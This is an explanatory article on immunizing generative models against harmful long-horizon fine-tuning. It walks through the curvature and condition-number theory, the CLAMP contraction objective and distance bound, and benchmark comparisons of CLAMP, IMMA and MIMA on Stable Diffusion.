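Meta-unlearning's protection faded as fine-tuning went on. Any method that trains against a short simulated attack runs this risk, because a real user can fine-tune for longer than the simulation did. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) proposes CLAMP (Contractive Long-horizon Attacker Mitigation via Progress-bounding) for this problem. CLAMP aims to make each step of harmful fine-tuning smaller than the one before, so that even thousands of steps add up to a limited distance. The curvature of the loss largely determines how far and how fast a user gets.

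### How curvature sets the pace

In the earlier one-weight example, starting ten times as far from the solution only doubled the number of steps, from 22 to 44. Curvature has a much larger effect. Near a minimum, the slope along a direction is the curvature $\lambda$ times the remaining distance, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies that distance by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 1 and a curvature of 0.1, 90% of the distance remains after each step, and a tenfold reduction takes 22 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 99% remains after each step, and the same reduction takes 230 steps.

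If the shallow direction were the only one, the user could raise the learning rate to 10 and again need only 22 steps. But if another direction had a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 10 would multiply the error there by −9 at every step, and training would diverge. The steep direction limits the learning rate to 2, and even just below that limit the shallow direction needs more than 100 steps. The user is therefore slowed down by the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, which is 100 here.

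Zheng et al. build their account of immunization on this ratio. They analyse linear models in which the user trains only a final layer on features that the released network supplies. The developer adds a term that raises the condition number for the harmful task, while keeping it low for the task the model was trained on. Li and colleagues give the term as

$$R(G)=\left[\frac{1}{2k}\lVert G\rVert_F^2-\frac12\sigma_{\min}^2\right]^{-1},$$

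where $G$ is the $k\times k$ matrix of products between the features, which determines the curvature of the user's loss, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is its smallest singular value. The bracket is half the gap between the average squared singular value and the smallest one. With singular values of 3 and 1, $R$ is 0.5. With 5 and 1, it is about 0.17, so lowering $R$ spreads the values apart.

A large condition number does not guarantee slow fine-tuning, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. In the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, a user whose error lies entirely in the steep direction removes it in one step at a learning rate of 1. Nguyen and colleagues derive lower limits on the loss that remains after $t+1$ steps, which have the form

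$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^*\ \ge\ A_t\bigl(L(\theta_0)-L^*\bigr)-\sum_{i=1}^{t}b_i\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2 .$$

$L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and the $b_i$ are positive factors. For ordinary learning rates, $A_t$ is $(1-1/\kappa)^{3(t+1)}$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. With $\kappa=100$, $A_t$ is still 0.74 after ten steps, but large gradients can remove the guarantee entirely. Fine-tuning is reliably slow only if the condition number is large and the gradients are small, so the released model should be in a flat region of the harmful loss.

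The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which rules out flat regions. It then follows that the squared length of the gradient is at least $2\sigma_{\min}(L-L^*)$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is now the smallest curvature. If the loss is 1 above its minimum and the smallest curvature is 0.01, the gradient has a length of at least 0.14. A shorter gradient at the same loss requires a smaller $\sigma_{\min}$, so the two conditions are closely connected within this theory.

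Neither account is based mainly on diffusion models. Zheng et al. developed theirs for linear models and also tested it on deep networks, and Nguyen and colleagues experimented on language models. Both also describe ways to slow a user's fine-tuning, but a user who keeps training can still succeed. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) raises this objection to methods based on the condition number, whose protection may not last. It proposes leading the user's training into a poor minimum and keeping it there, and CLAMP has a similar aim.

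### What makes the steps shrink

An unofficial summary of the CLAMP paper, Papernotes' *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, sets out the formulas and results in detail, though a summary of this kind may contain errors. It treats a fine-tuning step as a rule that takes the current weights $\omega$ and returns new ones, $T(\omega)$. The rule is a contraction if there is a number $c$ below 1 such that, for any two nearby settings of the weights,

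$$\lVert T(\omega)-T(\omega')\rVert\le c\,\lVert\omega-\omega'\rVert .$$

Take two successive points on the user's path, $\omega_t$ and $\omega_{t+1}$. The rule moves them to $\omega_{t+1}$ and $\omega_{t+2}$, so each step is at most $c$ times as long as the one before. Let $u_K$ be the next step after $K$ steps of training. However long the user continues, the weights can then move no further from $\omega_K$ than

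$$B=\lVert u_K\rVert\,(1+c+c^2+\dots)=\frac{\lVert u_K\rVert}{1-c}.$$

A limited distance also limits how far the harmful loss $L_H$ can fall. If $g_K$ is its gradient at $\omega_K$, and $q$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes within the distance $B$, the remaining fall is at most

$$\lVert g_K\rVert B+\frac{q}{2}B^2 .$$

The limit is very sensitive to $c$. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1 and $q$ is 2, so the next step has length 0.01. With $c=0.9$, the user can travel at most 0.1 further and lower the loss by at most 0.02. With $c=0.99$, these limits rise to 1 and 1.1.

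Contraction alone does not stop a model from learning a protected concept. On the loss $\theta^2/2$ with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9, so the update rule is a contraction with $c=0.9$. If a user starts at $\theta=1$, the first step is 0.1 and the total distance is at most $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$, which is exactly the distance to the minimum. The steps shrink because the model is approaching the minimum, where it has learned the concept completely.

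For CLAMP to work, the fine-tuning steps must therefore shrink toward zero while the harmful loss is still high. This could happen if the released weights lay near a shallow local minimum of that loss, far from the much lower minimum where the model draws the concept well. Fine-tuning would then get stuck at the shallow minimum.

The condition-number approach instead tries to slow fine-tuning down. For gradient descent, $c$ is the largest value of $|1-\eta\lambda|$ over all the curvatures. A curvature of 0.01 at a learning rate of 1 makes fine-tuning slow but raises $c$ to 0.99, and a flat direction raises it to 1, which removes the limit on the distance. A low $c$ means that fine-tuning converges quickly, which helps the developer only if it converges to a point that is bad for the user.

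### The objective

In each round of CLAMP, the developer simulates $K$ steps of fine-tuning on the protected concept, starting from the released weights $\theta$ and ending at $\omega_K$. They then change $\theta$ to lower

$$\lambda_P L_P+\lambda_1\max(0,\Delta-m)+\lambda_2\,s(\hat c-c_{\max})+\lambda_3\sum_{t=0}^{K}s(\kappa_{\min}-\hat\kappa_t)-\lambda_4L_H(\omega_0).$$

The factors $\lambda$ are weights that the developer chooses, and $s$ is the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$.

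$L_P$ is the loss on the tasks the model should still be able to do. For an image model, the natural choice would be a preservation loss like the one in GIFT.

The user's predicted total progress, $\Delta$, is the fall in loss over the $K$ simulated steps plus the limit on any further fall. The penalty applies only when $\Delta$ exceeds an allowance $m$.

To estimate $c$, the developer shifts $\omega_K$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in some direction $v$, applies one fine-tuning step to both the shifted and the unshifted weights, and compares the results:

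$$\hat c=\frac{\lVert T(\omega_K+\varepsilon v)-T(\omega_K)\rVert}{\varepsilon}.$$

The objective penalizes estimates above a target $c_{\max}$, which is itself below 1.

$\hat\kappa_t$ is the curvature along the user's own direction of travel. The developer measures the harmful loss at $\omega_t$ and at a small distance $\delta$ ahead and behind, then computes

$$\hat\kappa_t=\frac{L_H(\omega_t+\delta\hat u_t)-2L_H(\omega_t)+L_H(\omega_t-\delta\hat u_t)}{\delta^2},$$

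where $\hat u_t$ has length 1 and points along the step. If the three losses are 1.02, 1.00 and 1.02 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the curvature is 4. The objective penalizes curvature below $\kappa_{\min}$, because high curvature can make a step overshoot. Where the slope is 1, a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095 if the curvature is 1, but by nothing if the curvature is 20.

The developer can raise the curvature only so far. A step of 0.1 on a slope of 1 means a learning rate of 0.1, and at that rate contraction fails once the curvature reaches 20. The curvature has to be high enough to stop the user's steps from lowering the loss, but low enough that the steps keep shrinking. A user who halved the step length would also make progress again, lowering the loss by 0.025 per step.

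The last term raises the harmful loss at the start. Without it, the developer could lower $\Delta$ by training the model on the protected concept, since the user cannot improve a model that already draws the concept perfectly. But as in IMMA, there is no limit on how far this term can raise the loss, and only $L_P$ directly counters any damage it does to other concepts.

The developer can get all these quantities from ordinary losses and gradients, without computing the matrix of second derivatives. However, the developer has to trace the effect of $\theta$ through all $K$ simulated steps, which takes more memory or computing time as $K$ grows. IMMA avoids this by treating the fine-tuned parameters as fixed.

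### What the bound assumes

Sarker and colleagues describe the result as a closed-form bound that extends beyond the simulated steps. It holds only if the contraction condition and the rate $q$ are valid everywhere the user's fine-tuning takes the model, but the developer measures both only near the simulated path. Papernotes lists this as a limitation, along with the lack of tests for users who move far from that path or use an optimizer with adaptive step sizes.

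The estimate of $c$ can also be too low, because the true value is the greatest stretch over all directions and each probe measures only one. In the earlier example, with curvatures of 0.1 and 0.01 and a learning rate of 1, a probe along the steeper direction gives 0.9, but the true value is 0.99. The estimated limit on the distance would then be 10 times the length of the last step, when the correct limit is 100 times. A model with hundreds of millions of weights has far more directions than a few probes can cover.

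The derivation applies the same rule $T$ at every step, but each step of diffusion training draws a new picture, a new noise level and new noise. At the bottom of a hollow, the gradient is zero only on average, so the individual steps do not shrink to zero. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving, and over thousands of steps they might leave a shallow hollow. The bound is therefore safer to treat as a target for training the model than as a guarantee about what a user can do with it, and experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

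### Results on Stable Diffusion

The diffusion experiments compared CLAMP with IMMA on Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test directly whether immunized models could still be fine-tuned on harmless concepts, Sarker and colleagues also computed SGR for those concepts, where a low value is good. The table gives the figures from Papernotes in per cent.

| Concepts the user trains on | CLAMP | IMMA | Better if |
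|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 26.70 | 4.55 | High |
| Harmless | 7.66 | 13.94 | Low |

CLAMP reduced likeness to the protected concepts about three and a half times as much as likeness to the harmless ones. Fine-tuning on the harmless concepts still worked less well, with likeness falling by nearly 8%. On two image-classification datasets, the corresponding losses were −2.01% and −0.36%, so the immunized classifiers learned harmless tasks slightly better than the originals. The ability to learn harmless material seems harder to preserve in an image generator, though classification accuracy and image likeness are not on the same scale.

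By these figures, IMMA harmed the harmless concepts three times as much as the protected ones, which would make it counterproductive. Zheng and Yeh found far higher protection in most settings, although IMMA did almost as badly against DreamBooth when they measured likeness with CLIP. Differences in the concepts, the fine-tuning method or the strength of IMMA could explain the gap.

CLAMP's protection lasted. Its SGR on protected concepts was 25.18% early in fine-tuning and 28.64% late. SGR is relative to the ordinary model, so the rise may only mean that the ordinary model kept improving while the immunized one did not. A method based on the condition number scored −2.03% early and −5.78% late, so it gave Stable Diffusion no protection. On a dataset of car photographs, that method protected a classifier at first, but its score fell from 7.91% to 1.58%, while CLAMP's fell from 29.38% to 24.46%.

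The "late" measurement may not come very late in training for the image model. Papernotes labels the two measurements "10/5" and "50/35" epochs, apparently with the smaller number in each pair for Stable Diffusion. If the user trained on 20 pictures, one per step, 35 epochs would be 700 steps. That is more than in the original IMMA experiments, but fewer than the 2,500 in *GIFT* or the thousands for which CLAMP is intended.

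Models immunized with CLAMP produced images that looked like variants of noise. IMMA sometimes left recognizable shapes, so its effect was milder here than in *GIFT*.

The evidence is weakest on generation quality. Sarker and colleagues state that CLAMP preserves benign utility, but the diffusion results in Papernotes include neither FID nor classifier accuracy for other concepts before fine-tuning. The closest figure is for a small language model, LLaMA 3.2 1B, whose score on a set of science questions fell only from 52.3 to 51.9. That is weak evidence of how well an immunized Stable Diffusion draws a church or a fish.

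### The common test

Li and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, ran IMMA, CLAMP and MIMA on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using each method's official code or model files, and scored them the same way. Chris Thomas, one of the team, also co-wrote the CLAMP paper. They simulated a user training a LoRA adapter on 20 pictures for each artist, under the methods' original settings. They averaged SGR over CLIP, DINO and LPIPS and over five points during fine-tuning. The table gives the results in per cent, each followed by the standard deviation between runs.

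| Artist | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.63 ± 2.55 | 18.41 ± 1.09 |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.62 ± 2.26 | 40.08 ± 0.06 |
| Kilian Eng | 21.80 ± 5.62 | 21.47 ± 3.24 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.43 ± 1.19 | 30.52 ± 4.54 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.57 ± 0.36 | 37.18 ± 0.69 |
| Average | 20.0 | 29.5 |

IMMA's average agrees well with the results of its developers, Zheng and Yeh, whose figures for the same five artists average 18.2% over the three measures. A second group has therefore reproduced IMMA's protection of styles under matching conditions, and the 4.55% in the CLAMP experiments is not typical of what IMMA can do.

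CLAMP comes out ahead again, but by a much smaller margin. Its SGR is about one and a half times IMMA's here, compared with nearly six times in the CLAMP experiments. The whole advantage comes from the results for Edlin, Kinkade and McKernan. For Van Gogh and Eng, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs.

MIMA averaged 20.8% over four groups of artists. The next table compares its score for each group with IMMA's average score for the same artists.

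| Artists | MIMA, together | IMMA, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Eng, Kinkade, McKernan | 25.6 | 21.3 |
| McKernan, Van Gogh | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| Eng, McKernan | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Eng, Monet, Edlin | 15.6 | not tested on Monet |

On the three groups with scores for both methods, MIMA averages 22.5% and IMMA 21.5%, so protecting two or three artists together did little or nothing to weaken the protection of each one. The comparison is rough because MIMA's scores vary by up to eight points between runs and the two methods started from differently erased models.

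These scores cannot show which method a developer should prefer, because Li and colleagues' main results measure protection but not the loss of general quality. CLAMP may have scored higher because it is a better method, or because its standard settings change the model more and do more damage to other concepts.

The shared author may have made it easier to run CLAMP well, but the paper's main conclusion is unfavourable to CLAMP too. Every method's protection weakened, and sometimes vanished, when the user's fine-tuning differed from what the developer had simulated.
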